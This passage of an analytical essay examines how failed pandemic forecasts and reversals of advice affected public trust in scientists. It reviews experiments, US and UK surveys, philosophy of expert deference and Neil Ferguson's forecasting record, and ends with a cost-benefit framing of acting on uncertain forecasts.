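Kreps and Kriner also tested messages that played down uncertainty and emphasized catastrophe, in the style of an article in The Atlantic that called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice". These messages raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mostly among people with less scientific knowledge. Cornell University titled its press release *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020). The researchers feared that confidence would erode later, but the immediate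 effect was the opposite.

Kreps and Kriner found that people reacted badly when they learned that an outcome was worse than scientists had estimated, and concluded that reversals "may temper these effects or even reduce scientific trust". Their caution is appropriate because each experiment took place in one sitting, so no participant accepted a confident projection and later watched it fail.

Two British experiments came closer to testing a confident claim followed by a correction. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 UK adults in November 2020 to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine. Half read a confident version, in which the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective and would significantly drive down infections. The other half read that it was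 between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Both groups then read that, according to the best research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement, so the caution had not reduced trust. Both lost trust after the bad news, but the group that had read the confident version lost 0.34 standard deviations more. That group's intention to get vaccinated also fell further, but the final gap in intention between the groups was smaller, at 0.20, and could have been due to chance.

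The true figure, 40%, lay outside the cautious range, so the cautious speaker should have looked wrong too. Something in the cautious announcement other than the range must therefore have protected trust, perhaps the admission that the government didn't yet know some things. The experiment can't show which part did so, because the two announcements differed in several ways at once. The participants were also younger than the general public and mostly women, and they had little trust in the government to begin with.

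Stedtnitz and colleagues varied only what people were told about uncertainty. On 22 December 2020, they gave 2,165 UK residents an estimate of either the effectiveness or the safety of a hypothetical vaccine. Some saw a single figure, some also saw a range, and others saw a range with an explanation of why the figure was uncertain. After answering some questions about themselves, they all read an update that placed the vaccine at the bad end of the range. For safety, for example, the estimated rate of serious side effects rose from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000.

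The range did not initially reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated. Its only negative effect at that stage was a fall of 0.16 points, on a seven-point scale, in how safe people thought the vaccine was, and this appeared only when the researchers explained the uncertainty. After the update on effectiveness, people who had seen a range were significantly more willing to have the vaccine than people who had seen the single figure. The difference for safety was in the same direction but just short of statistical significance. However, seeing a range did little to maintain people's ratings of the vaccine itself.

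This experiment supports publishing ranges, but it did not test whether ranges affect trust in scientists or in the manufacturer. Batteux and colleagues tested the effect on trust in a government representative. Neither experiment directly shows that scientists lose trust when their confident forecasts fail, although it would be surprising if they did not.

### When official advice changes

Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, tested the effects of reversals in health guidance. In October 2020 they recruited 300 people in Canada and the United States and showed them four short passages, on masks, spread without symptoms, distancing and children. Half read a version that stressed consistency, such as that officials had advised masks months ago and still did. The other half read a version that stressed change,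 such as that officials had advised against masks months ago and now recommended them. The researchers could write both versions of the mask passage because the advice had changed in the spring.

People who read about the changes rated scientists 0.44 points lower for expertise and 0.36 points lower for trustworthiness, on seven-point scales. Ratings of public health authorities also fell, though the drop in their trustworthiness was not quite statistically significant. Intentions to get vaccinated did not change. Canadians became less willing to download a contact-tracing app, but Americans did not.

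In a second study, with 1,399 Americans, some people first read a 98-word message explaining that science improves as better evidence arrives, so an authority that always follows the best evidence will change its advice. Without this message, reading about changes in advice lowered the trustworthiness of public health authorities from 5.17 to 4.80. With it, the scores were 4.98 for consistent advice and 5.08 for changed advice, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

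When the advice that followed was consistent, people who had read the warning rated the authorities as less expert than did people who had not. The warning also came from researchers with nothing to defend, and Gretton and colleagues suspect that the public might dismiss the same words from an official as an excuse. They had no neutral group, so they can't say whether changing advice lowers trust or consistent advice raises it.

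Responses to reversals were much more favorable when McCabe and Donnelly asked people about them directly. Only 13% of their UK panel said they trusted government advice less when it changed because of new scientific evidence, while 44% said they trusted it more. But the wording of the question included a good reason for the change. Someone who thinks the evidence was available all along, as it partly was for airborne spread, would not attribute the reversal to new evidence.

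In these experiments, the later news was also worse than the earlier claim, or called for more caution. The vaccine worked less well, the death toll was higher, or masks turned out to be necessary. British critics of the modellers complain mainly about errors in the opposite direction, such as the chart with 4,000 deaths a day and the Omicron scenarios. Gretton and colleagues note that nobody knows whether people react as badly when they learn that scientists were too cautious. People might forgive a false alarm as prudence, or resent it more if they blame it for the loss of their business or their children's missed schooling.

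### The American surveys

Fewer Americans have confidence in scientists than at the start of the pandemic, though most still do. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how confident they are that scientists act in the public's best interests. The share with at least a fair amount of confidence was 86% in January 2019 and 87% in April 2020. It fell to 73% by October 2023 and was 76% a year later. Between April 2020 and October 2024, it fell from 91% to 88% among Democrats and from 85% to 66% among Republicans.

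The party gap in trust in science is fairly new. In *American Trust in Science & Institutions in the Time of COVID-19*, Hatton, Barry and colleagues (2022) cite Gallup polls in which 72% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats had a lot of confidence in science in 1975. By 2021, the figures were 45% for Republicans and 79% for Democrats.

Hatton and colleagues also surveyed the same group of Americans four times between April 2020 and the summer of 2021. Trust in science among Republicans fell by 11 percentage points, from about 80%, while among Democrats it stayed between 85% and 89%. Republicans' trust in particular sources of pandemic information fell much further.

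| Source of information | Republicans who trusted it, April 2020 | Summer 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 82% | 60% |
| National Institutes of Health | 77% | 38% |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 75% | 43% |
| International health agencies | 52% | 23% |

Much of this decline came after the November 2020 election. That timing fits a political explanation, since Joe Biden's administration took over the federal agencies in January. But the CDC also made some of its most visible reversals in those months, including changes to its mask advice for vaccinated people. The decline in trust in the National Institutes of Health is stronger evidence for a political explanation. The NIH mainly funds and conducts research and does not issue the country's mask rules, yet it lost even more trust than the CDC. Its best-known scientist, Anthony Fauci, had become a frequent target of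 Republican politicians.

The loss of trust extended to people who had made no public predictions. *Polarization, the Pandemic, and Public Trust in Health System Actors* describes national surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which about three in ten Republicans said the pandemic had reduced their trust in their own doctors.

Trust in science was closely related to support for public health measures. Hatton and colleagues found that, after controlling for party, age, income and other differences, support for masks was 34 percentage points higher among people who trusted science a lot than among people who did not trust it at all. The gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans was 21 points. This does not prove that trust caused the support, because people who hated wearing masks may have come to distrust the scientists who recommended them.

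The public still trusts scientists far more than the government they advise. In September 2025, only about 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most or all of the time, according to a Pew figure cited in *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks* (Shin, 2026).

### The British surveys

In Britain, trust in government fell most clearly. The British Social Attitudes survey found in 2023 that 45% of people almost never trusted governments to put the country's needs above their party's interests, about twice the share in 2020.

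In McCabe and Donnelly's survey, 40% of the panel rated the use of models more reliable during the pandemic than before it, and 15% rated it less reliable. Many people wrote that they trusted the scientists but not the politicians, and some said their trust had fallen because ministers did not listen to the scientists. One person who had gone from high trust to none blamed the government for repeatedly changing its advice.

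These results have limitations. The panel answered both sets of questions in July 2021, so the "before" figures rely on memory, which later events could have influenced. Most respondents had not known before the pandemic that models informed health policy, so their "before" scores are unlikely to have been firm opinions. Donnelly also co-wrote Report 9. The survey took place more than a week before Neil Ferguson called 100,000 daily cases "almost inevitable", and months before the Omicron scenarios, so it could not measure how people reacted to the most prominent forecasts that were too high.

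McCabe and Donnelly asked the same questions of 202 people they reached through Twitter, many through accounts linked to public health or modelling. In this group, 38% had no trust in the government's advice and 26% thought less of the models than before. A journalist or scientist who judged public opinion from replies on Twitter would have overestimated the damage.

### How much of the fall came from failed predictions?

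No study can measure how much confident claims and reversals changed public trust, because failed predictions, political conflict, rule-breaking and the restrictions themselves affected the same people at the same time.

The effect of confident claims and reversals on public trust is hard to separate from the effects of other events at the time. On 5 May 2020, Ferguson stepped back from SAGE after the Telegraph revealed that he had received a visitor at home, against the lockdown rules. Sue Denim's attack on his code appeared the next day. Someone who trusted him less by the end of that week might have been reacting to the visitor, the code, or six weeks of lockdown. The same problem arises in December 2021, when the British public learned about parties in Downing Street, received new restrictions and saw the Omicron scenarios within about two weeks.

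Rule-breaking is the best supported of the four causes. On 22 May 2020, newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, had travelled from London to Durham during the lockdown. *The Cummings effect*, a letter to The Lancet by Daisy Fancourt and colleagues at University College London, used a large survey that was already tracking confidence in government. Confidence in the UK government fell in England straight after the story, while confidence in the devolved governments in Scotland and Wales did not fall in the same way. All three nations were living through the same epidemic, so the scandal probably caused the fall in England. But the survey measured trust in government, and no comparable study shows how a failed forecast affects trust in scientists.

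Comparing Democrats with Republicans does not show how much failed forecasts reduced trust in scientists. Both lived through the same failures, and confidence in scientists fell by 3 points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans. The Republican decline cannot be split into 3 points caused by the failures and 16 caused by politics, because politics may have raised Democrats' trust while failed forecasts lowered it, and the two parties' supporters heard about different failures. A reversal on masks might also do little harm to trust until a politician or television presenter brings it up every night, and then there is no sensible way to divide the damage between the reversal and the repetition.

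The party difference rules out the simplest account, that scientists made bad predictions and the public as a whole stopped believing them. So does the British panel's higher rating of models in 2021, after Report 9, the argument over the code and the 4,000 chart. Nearly a quarter of that panel said they had not been aware of epidemic modelling during the pandemic, so they are unlikely to have lost trust because a projection failed.

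In experiments, a failed claim or a reversal can lower trust by roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation when researchers show it to people and ask about their trust straight away. To estimate how much of the actual decline in trust came from real failures and reversals, we would also need to know how many people noticed each one and how long the effect lasted.

The summer of 2021 was a better opportunity than most to measure how a failed forecast affects trust. Ferguson made his forecast on 18 July, it had plainly failed by early August, and no lockdown came in between. Researchers could have surveyed the same people about their trust in scientists in mid-July and again in mid-August, asked whether they had heard the forecast, and compared those who had with those who had not.

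## When a non-expert should believe an expert

Surveys and experiments measure how much people trust scientists, but not how much they should. In March 2020, a British newspaper reader could learn within ten days that half a million people might die and that half the country might already have caught the virus. University scientists had produced both claims with epidemic models. The reader could not check either model and had no time to learn how.

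### Hardwig's case for deference

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself. He imagines a scientist who has good evidence for a claim and a layperson who has none. The layperson hasn't done the research, couldn't do it, can't judge its quality and may not understand it. But the layperson can still have good reasons to think the scientist has good reasons, for example because the scientist has studied the subject for years. Hardwig thinks this makes the layperson's belief rational, because otherwise most of what educated people believe would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society discovered more.

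In Hardwig's view, laypeople may raise objections, but experts must judge whether they are any good. A reader who noticed that Report 9's no-response scenario assumed unchanged behaviour had found a real weakness. Hardwig would tell that reader to ask epidemiologists how much it mattered.

Scientists defer to each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Neil Ferguson's team likewise relied on clinicians to estimate how many patients would need critical care, and on NHS England to say how many beds it could find, so anyone who trusted Report 9 was also trusting these sources.

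Hardwig allows that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, won't admit a mistake, is protecting colleagues or is giving in to pressure from others in the field. He thinks these faults matter less among specialists, who can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves. But in March 2020 specialists outside Imperial could not inspect the program behind Report 9, so this safeguard was weaker than usual. By Hardwig's reasoning, the report deserved less deference in March than in June, after outsiders had re-run the code.

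He also claims that experts' opinions are better than laypeople's only on questions where sustained study is necessary and improves judgment. Years of study don't help anyone predict lottery numbers, for example. Epidemiologists can estimate deaths three weeks ahead fairly well, because most of the people who will die by then have already caught the virus. Deaths six months ahead depend on what governments and frightened people do in the meantime, and it is much less clear that studying epidemics helps anyone predict that.

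Hardwig concedes that a layperson has no method for choosing between experts who disagree. He compares the layperson to a patient with conflicting diagnoses, who still shouldn't diagnose himself. Unless there is a way to rank the experts, the layperson must suspend belief or choose on some basis that isn't rational.

### Five kinds of evidence

Another philosopher, Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks that laypeople can sometimes rank them. He lists five kinds of evidence that a person might use to choose between two experts:

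- the arguments that each gives for their own view and against the other's
- how many other experts agree with each
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

In the spring of 2020 these differed greatly in how useful they were.

Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric ones, which only specialists can judge, and exoteric ones, which anyone can. Report 9's fatality rate was esoteric in March, but any reader could repeat the multiplication that turned it into a death toll and see that the headline number did not depend on anything hidden in the computer model.

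Simple arithmetic was even more useful for checking Sunetra Gupta, one of Imperial's critics. In May, anyone who knew Britain's population and official death count could rule out the lower end of her range for the fatality rate. The upper end, one in 1,000, implied that about 36 million people in Britain had already caught the virus, and a layperson had to wait for antibody surveys to learn that far fewer had.

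Laypeople who can't assess experts' arguments can sometimes still judge how a dispute between them went. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, Goldman takes this as a sign that the first knows more. Imperial's team had a mixed record on this test. When American commentators accused Ferguson of cutting his forecast from 500,000 deaths to 20,000, he could point to a report whose results covered both figures. When Sue Denim complained that CovidSim gave different results from the same random seed, the developers first replied that users should average many runs, which didn't answer the complaint. A reader who followed both disputes could reasonably have concluded that Imperial's team was better at epidemiology than at software. Goldman warns against judging by speed and polish, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have those too.

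A non-expert could not settle the dispute between the professors by comparing credentials. Ferguson, Gupta and John Ioannidis all held posts at leading universities. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Professor Neil Ferguson OBE FMedSci* calls Ferguson "an outstandingly talented mathematical epidemiologist", but Ioannidis was also distinguished, largely for finding faults in medical research, which is a different skill from forecasting an epidemic. Credentials were more useful for judging which subjects each person was qualified to speak about. Denim's years as a programmer were a good reason to listen to complaints about missing tests, but not to accept a proposal to end funding for academic epidemiology.

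Interests can distort research badly. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The interests of the two sides in 2020 did not differ so clearly. The pandemic made modellers important, and Goldman warns that a whole field may exaggerate its findings to outsiders to win money or recognition. But critics also gained attention by contradicting the official advice, and the website Lockdown Sceptics had plainly taken a side. Ferguson's breach of the lockdown rules, which the Telegraph revealed in May, was a reason to doubt his judgement about his own conduct, but not evidence about the fatality rate.

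*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* replies to Goldman and his successors. It agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling the disputed question themselves, but argues that we should stop looking for a way to choose between experts. The spring of 2020 partly supports this pessimism, since experts' credentials and interests hardly helped laypeople choose between them. But the problem was not always hopeless, because a reader with a calculator could still rule out a claim by an Oxford professor.

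### Why agreement can add so little

British ministers often defended their decisions by saying that they were following the science, which suggested that scientists agreed. Goldman uses probability theory to show when agreement should persuade anyone. Let H be the claim that an unchecked epidemic would overwhelm British hospitals, and suppose that two teams, X and Y, both assert it. Their agreement multiplies the odds of H by:

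[P(X asserts H, if H is true) / P(X asserts H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

Suppose X would assert H 90% of the time if H were true and 30% of the time if H were false. The first ratio is then 3, so someone who began with even odds should now be 75% sure of H. The second ratio depends on how Y reached its view.

| How team Y works | Y agrees with X, if H is true | Y agrees with X, if H is false | Second ratio | Confidence in H |
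|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate data and methods | 90% | 30% | 3 | 90% |
| Own model, but some of the same data | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 82% |
| Copies X | 100% | 100% | 1 | 75% |

Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement with a first adds no evidence whenever the second is just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right. This can happen even if the second expert didn't copy the first.

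Agreement among more teams may not help much if they all share a source of error. Suppose that, if a claim were false, there would be a 20% chance that the early data would mislead every team into asserting it. Then the teams' agreement can multiply the odds that the claim is true by at most five, however many teams there are. Someone who started with even odds could reach no more than about 83% confidence on that evidence.

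SPI-M-O's teams wrote their own programs, but they had much the same early data, and their models shared the assumption that people's behaviour stays the same until policy changes. If that assumption was badly wrong, the models would tend to be wrong together.

According to Goldman, a second expert can add weight to a conclusion by reaching it through a separate route, such as a different experiment, or by examining the first expert's reasons, looking for objections and finding that the objections fail. SPI-M-O tried to do both by having teams work independently and then debate the results. The public saw only the agreed statement, so a layperson couldn't tell how much of the agreement came from separate work and how much from one team persuading the others.

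In March 2020, intensive care units in northern Italy were running out of beds. This was stronger evidence that hospitals could be overwhelmed than another simulation would have been, because the patient counts did not depend on a British model. However, it could not confirm a figure of 510,000 deaths.

Goldman's argument also implies that a small group whose members think independently can deserve more weight than a large one that repeats its leaders, so Ioannidis and Gupta were not wrong merely because they were outnumbered. The same standard applies to their supporters, so ten columnists who had all read the same article about CovidSim's code did not provide ten independent reasons to distrust it.

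### The argument from Ferguson's record

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to judge a claim that only experts can judge today. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. A person who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't.

In May 2020 British commentators used this kind of evidence against Imperial. Matt Ridley, a science writer, and the MP David Davis listed three of Ferguson's supposed failures in the Telegraph: as many as 136,000 deaths from mad cow disease, 65,000 from swine flu and 200 million from bird flu. Each disease, they wrote, had killed only hundreds of people. Barth's Notes' *A Note on a Media Version of Neil Ferguson’s “Track Record”* (2020), a blog post, quotes the column and traces the figures. Similar lists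 circulated on social media and in American magazines. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Ferguson's earlier predictions failed.
2. A scientist whose earlier predictions failed will probably fail again.
3. So Report 9 deserved no trust.

The reasoning is respectable in outline, since it applies the test that Goldman recommends. Whether it works depends on what Ferguson had predicted.

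### What the earlier predictions were

| Subject and year | What Ferguson or his team said | Kind of claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human form of BSE, 2000 | 63 to 136,000 cases | Range consistent with deaths so far | 178 UK cases |
| Human form of BSE, 2002 | 50 to 50,000 future deaths from beef | 95% range | About 94 deaths after 2000 |
| BSE in sheep, 2002 | Upper limit of 150,000 deaths | Worst-case scenario | No such epidemic |
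| Human form of BSE, 2003 | 40 future deaths, range 9 to 540 | Forecast with a 95% range | About 57 deaths after 2002 |
| Foot and mouth, 2001 | No known forecast of human deaths | None | No reported human deaths |
| Bird flu, 2005 | About 200 million deaths worldwide | Scenario, scaled up from 1918 | 455 deaths by 2020, and no pandemic |
| Swine flu, 2009 | Government figure of 65,000 UK deaths | Reasonable worst case | 457 deaths |

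People who eat beef infected with BSE, or mad cow disease, can develop variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease. In 2000 nobody knew how long vCJD took to develop. According to a book by the science journalist Philip Yam, quoted on Barth's Notes, Ferguson's team expected only several hundred cases if the incubation period was under 20 years. The figure of 136,000 came from assuming that the period could be as long as 60 years, which Ferguson called unusual but impossible to rule out.

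*Estimating the human health risk from possible BSE infection* (Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues, 2002) gave a range of 50 to 50,000 future deaths, with the upper end rising to 150,000 when the team added its worst case for BSE in sheep. Nobody knew whether any British sheep had caught BSE, and Ferguson said the team had not tried to estimate how likely this was (*CJD from sheep could kill thousands*, on the farming news site FWi).

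A year later, with fewer people dying each year, the team's ranges had become much narrower. *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2003) used the 121 deaths up to the end of 2002 and projected 40 more, with a 95% range of 9 to 540. Adding data from a survey of stored appendixes, one of which had shown signs of infection, raised the estimate to 100 and the upper limit to 2,600.

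*Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK had recorded 178 cases by 2024, and none since 2016. Subtracting the earlier deaths leaves about 57 after 2002, so the Imperial team's best estimate of 40 was close. All of the team's ranges contained the outcome, though the ranges from 2000 and 2002 were so wide that this was no great achievement. Their width reflected how little anyone knew. According to the Guardian, in an account also quoted by Barth's Notes, other people were then predicting 2 million infections, and the Imperial team's work helped to defuse demands for huge NHS spending on vCJD.

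The Academy of Medical Sciences credits Ferguson with helping to produce the first reliable estimates of how large the vCJD epidemic could become. His peers therefore honoured him partly for the kind of upper limit that newspapers later listed among his failures. If a 95% range is well calibrated, with equal risks at each end, the outcome will exceed the upper limit only about once in 40 times, so a journalist who quotes only the upper limits can make a perfect forecaster look wrong the other 39 times.

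One vCJD forecast does look bad, though it is not on the usual list. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2010 paper that gave a median of 390 future cases, with a 95% range of 84 to 3,000. Only a handful have occurred since. More could still appear because incubation may take decades, but Roberts and colleagues estimate a 48% chance of no further cases.

*So the real scandal is*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes the columnist John Fund's claim that Ferguson predicted up to 150,000 deaths in connection with the 2001 foot and mouth outbreak. The claim seems to be a mistake. Scottish fact-checkers at The Ferret found no evidence of any such forecast (*Fact check*, 2020). The disease rarely infects people, and the number matches the worst case for BSE in sheep.

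A more serious complaint concerns foot and mouth, where modelling by Ferguson's team was central to a policy of mass culling in which farmers lost millions of animals. Barth's Notes names two prominent critics of the policy, Michael Thrusfield, a professor of veterinary epidemiology at Edinburgh, and Alex Donaldson, who headed the Pirbright animal health laboratory. Their criticism was a legitimate reason for caution about the team's advice in 2020. But expert disagreement about a policy is not evidence that a forecast failed, and nobody can observe how the outbreak would have gone without the cull.

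The bird flu figure came from an August 2005 interview with the Guardian. Ferguson said that about 40 million people had died in the 1918 flu pandemic and that the world now had six times as many people, "so you could scale it up to around 200 million people probably". He was describing a possible pandemic as bad as the one in 1918, and the bird flu strain H5N1 never caused a pandemic. The Independent reported at the time that other scientists' figures for a flu pandemic ranged from under 2 million deaths to 360 million. The same month, Imperial's press release *Preventing a global pandemic of avian flu is feasible* (2005) publicised a study Ferguson had led on how to stop such a pandemic.

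Ferguson was less alarmed about H5N1 than many of his colleagues. In a book review for Times Higher Education, *Well-founded fears of some fowl times yet to come*, Ferguson (2006) questioned whether there was good evidence that the strain made a human pandemic more likely, and wrote that "the odds are that there will be no human pandemic" within five years. The swine flu pandemic began in 2009, so his forecast was too reassuring. The miss was mild, since "the odds are" claims little more than a probability above 50%, but it does not fit the view that he always exaggerates.

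The government's Chief Medical Officer announced a worst case of 65,000 swine flu deaths on 16 July 2009, when about 30 people in the UK had died. PharmaTimes' *Swine flu* reports that MPs later concluded the figure was useful to hospital planners but led to sensational reporting. The Ferret says the government based it on Ferguson's modelling. Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011) records that Ferguson told MPs a reasonable worst case is "a subjective term", and that they heard the figure fell repeatedly as data arrived. A worst case 140 times the actual death toll is reason to question its assumptions, but it was never a forecast that 65,000 people would die.

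The first premise is therefore mostly false, but that does not give Ferguson a good track record. Because a mild outcome cannot prove a worst-case estimate wrong, such an estimate cannot earn a scientist much credit either. If nearly all of a scientist's famous numbers are worst cases, the public has hardly any record to judge and must rely on other evidence.

### How many forecasts make a track record

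Even a list of real failures would have to be long enough for a reader to tell bad judgement from bad luck. Suppose one forecaster is well calibrated, so her 75% ranges contain the answer 75% of the time. Another is overconfident, and his ranges contain it only 45% of the time, about as often as those of the British experts in Recchia and colleagues' survey.

With four independent forecasts from each forecaster, a reader might distrust anyone with no more than one success. The reader would then wrongly distrust the calibrated forecaster about 5% of the time, but would correctly distrust the overconfident one only 39% of the time. With 20 forecasts from each, the reader could distrust anyone with 11 or fewer successes. The error rate for the calibrated forecaster would then be about 4%, and the reader would detect the overconfident one 87% of the time. Smaller faults take many more forecasts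 to detect. The reader would need more than 100 to tell a 75% success rate from a 65% one about as reliably.

The list of Ferguson's forecasts provides far fewer than 20 tests. The vCJD ranges all concern the same epidemic, so they count as little more than one test. The bird flu and swine flu entries contain no forecasts of deaths, and the foot and mouth entry contains no forecasts at all. Adding the book review brings the total to about two. The list also omits his work on Ebola and Zika, as Barth's Notes points out, and because it was selected to embarrass him, it would be a poor sample even if it were longer.

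An expert's past forecasts also have to resemble the one in question. Someone could easily be good at estimating vCJD deaths and bad at estimating the first wave of COVID-19. The first task required guessing at an incubation period that might last decades, while the second required measuring a doubling time of a few days, and errors would show within weeks.

Commentators seldom judged the critics' records in the same way. Ioannidis gave a figure of 10,000 American deaths to illustrate what would follow if only 1% of Americans were infected. The method that Ridley and Davis used on Ferguson would unfairly treat this as a prediction that was wrong by a factor of more than 30 before the year ended. But Ioannidis also made a real forecast of fewer than 40,000 American deaths, which failed by the end of April, before the Telegraph published its list. A reader who thought one bad forecast disqualified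 Ferguson should have disqualified Ioannidis as well. If the standard is 20 scored forecasts, neither man had a record that a layperson could use in May 2020.

Ferguson's later wrong predictions are fairer evidence, especially his 2021 claim that 100,000 cases a day was "almost inevitable". They are a reason to discount what he said about the following winter, but nobody could have used them to judge Report 9 when it came out.

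The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. A bad record is a reason to trust a scientist less, and perhaps to correct for a known bias. Suppose a reader in March 2020 believed that Ferguson always exaggerated fourfold. Report 9 estimated that under the best mitigation policy, demand for critical care beds would be at least eight times the supply, so this reader should still have expected demand to be at least twice the supply.

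### The case for distrust

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research gives better reasons for distrust than the list of Ferguson's predictions. Over about two decades, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that these experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Well-read people forecasting outside their own specialism did about as well as the specialists, and simple statistical rules that extended recent trends did better than either.

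The experts whom journalists consulted most often were overconfident, which fits another of Tetlock's findings. Using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms, he distinguished "hedgehogs," who explain everything with one big idea, from "foxes," who draw on many sources and often change their minds. The hedgehogs made worse forecasts, especially over long periods, but their confident stories suit television. Familiarity may therefore be a bad reason for viewers to trust a scientist.

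The philosopher Moti Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that under uncertainty experts' judgements are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', or even than chance, and that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases. If this is true of epidemic forecasting, Hardwig's case for deference does not apply to it, because that case covers only subjects in which study makes people more accurate.

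A sceptic in March 2020 could also have correctly pointed out that Imperial had not released its code, that the country's best-known modeller had no long public record of scored forecasts, and that the committee's models agreed partly because they shared assumptions.

Tetlock's results do not transfer to every claim an epidemiologist makes. His experts were forecasting events such as elections and wars, which have no equivalent of the three-week delay between infection and death. The results apply best to forecasts of how people and governments will behave months ahead, where the pandemic modellers did badly. They also apply to famous critics. Journalists sought out Ioannidis and Gupta too, and both made bolder claims in interviews than in their first publications.

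### What would replace the experts

People who stop listening to experts still have to form beliefs about the epidemic. In Recchia and colleagues' April 2020 survey, the ranges that the British public gave contained the correct answer less than a third as often as the experts' ranges did. Mizrahi's claim that experts are no better than novices therefore seems wrong for this subject.

Laypeople also underestimated deaths by more than the experts did. A person who thought the experts were exaggerating and relied on their own judgement instead would typically have made a less accurate estimate.

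Tetlock's experts beat a group of undergraduates who had only brief summaries to work from, so his work does not support relying on instinct either. Simple extrapolation outperformed the experts, and in later forecasting tournaments Tetlock and his colleagues got good results by averaging many people's forecasts and giving more weight to those with good records. These methods are better alternatives to a famous scientist than instinct is, but both still use expert knowledge, because someone has to collect the hospital data and know that deaths lag infections.

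A rival is the most tempting replacement for a distrusted expert, but needs the same checks. In May 2020, a reader who gave up on Ferguson because of his record and turned to Gupta would have replaced a fatality rate estimate of about 1% with one that the death count had partly ruled out. Giving up on all experts is no better. In a paper for journalists on handling conflicting experts, the Reuters Institute (2026) uses "epistemic nihilism" to mean the view that no source of knowledge can be trusted. A person who held this view would have no reason to believe the critics of lockdown either.

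### When partial trust is reasonable

A layperson doesn't have to accept or reject everything a scientist says, because a single report contains claims of very different quality. A layperson can reasonably put a good deal of trust in a claim if study of the subject is known to improve forecasts of that kind, if evidence from a separate source supports it, and if other specialists can inspect the work and would gain by finding a fault. It also helps if the forecaster has revised their estimates when the data changed, as Ferguson's team did when it cut its upper limit for future vCJD deaths from 50,000 to 540.

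When only some of these conditions hold, a layperson can accept an expert's central estimate without accepting the expert's confidence in it. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest how much to widen the expert's range. If errors follow a bell curve around the estimate, ranges that contain the answer 45% of the time must be about twice as wide to contain it 75% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the experts in that survey also tended to guess too low, and widening a range does not correct that bias.

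In March 2020, these tests would have supported some of Report 9's claims more than others. The claim that an unchecked epidemic would overwhelm hospitals deserved a lot of trust, because a separate British model supported it, Italian hospitals were already in trouble, and it would have held even if the estimated fatality rate was far off. The figure of 510,000 deaths deserved less trust. A reader could check the multiplication but not the fatality rate, and the scenario assumed that nobody would react to the virus, so it was sensible to read the figure as "hundreds of thousands, if nothing changes".

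The low death tolls projected under suppression deserved the least trust. They depended on how much people in Britain would reduce their contacts under rules the country had never tried, and on the government acting before the epidemic grew too large. No other country had kept such measures in place long enough to show whether the projections were realistic.

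## Acting on an uncertain forecast when the stakes are high

A minister can doubt a forecast and still have good reason to act on it, much as people board up their windows for a hurricane that will probably miss their street, although lockdowns cost far more than boards. Whether a doubtful forecast justifies action depends on the expense and harm of acting, what acting prevents, and what happens if the minister waits to find out more.

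### The decision in numbers

Let p be the probability that a forecast is right, L the loss that acting would prevent if the forecast is right, and C the loss that acting would cause. On average, acting is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

Suppose modellers forecast a wave of infections that will overwhelm hospitals. If they are right, early restrictions will prevent £10 billion of harm, with deaths and illness converted into money. The restrictions cost £2 billion whether or not the wave comes. A minister should impose them if she thinks the forecast has more than a 20% chance of being right. At 30%, she thinks the forecast is probably wrong, but the restrictions still prevent £3 billion of harm on average, which is more than they cost.

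If a policymaker imposes restrictions whenever there is a 30% chance of a wave, then 70% of the time no wave will arrive and the restrictions will look like a waste. The absence of a wave therefore does not show that acting on the forecast was a mistake.

The cost of acting is uncertain too. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the restrictions cost £1 billion and a 30% chance that they cost £8 billion, because firms never reopen and children fall behind at school. The average cost is then £3.1 billion, so the minister should act only if she is more than 31% confident in the forecast. At 30%, she should hold back, though the decision is close. If her advisers give her detailed projections of deaths but nothing comparable on the damage from restrictions, she may well use the £1 billion figure and act.

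She might also wait. In a version of the example where the cost is again fixed at £2 billion, a survey will show within a week whether the forecast is right.

| Choice | Calculation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 30% × £10bn − £2bn | £1.0bn |
| Wait, if £6bn of harm is still preventable in a week | 30% × (£6bn − £2bn) | £1.2bn |
| Wait, if only £4bn is still preventable | 30% × (£4bn − £2bn) | £0.6bn |

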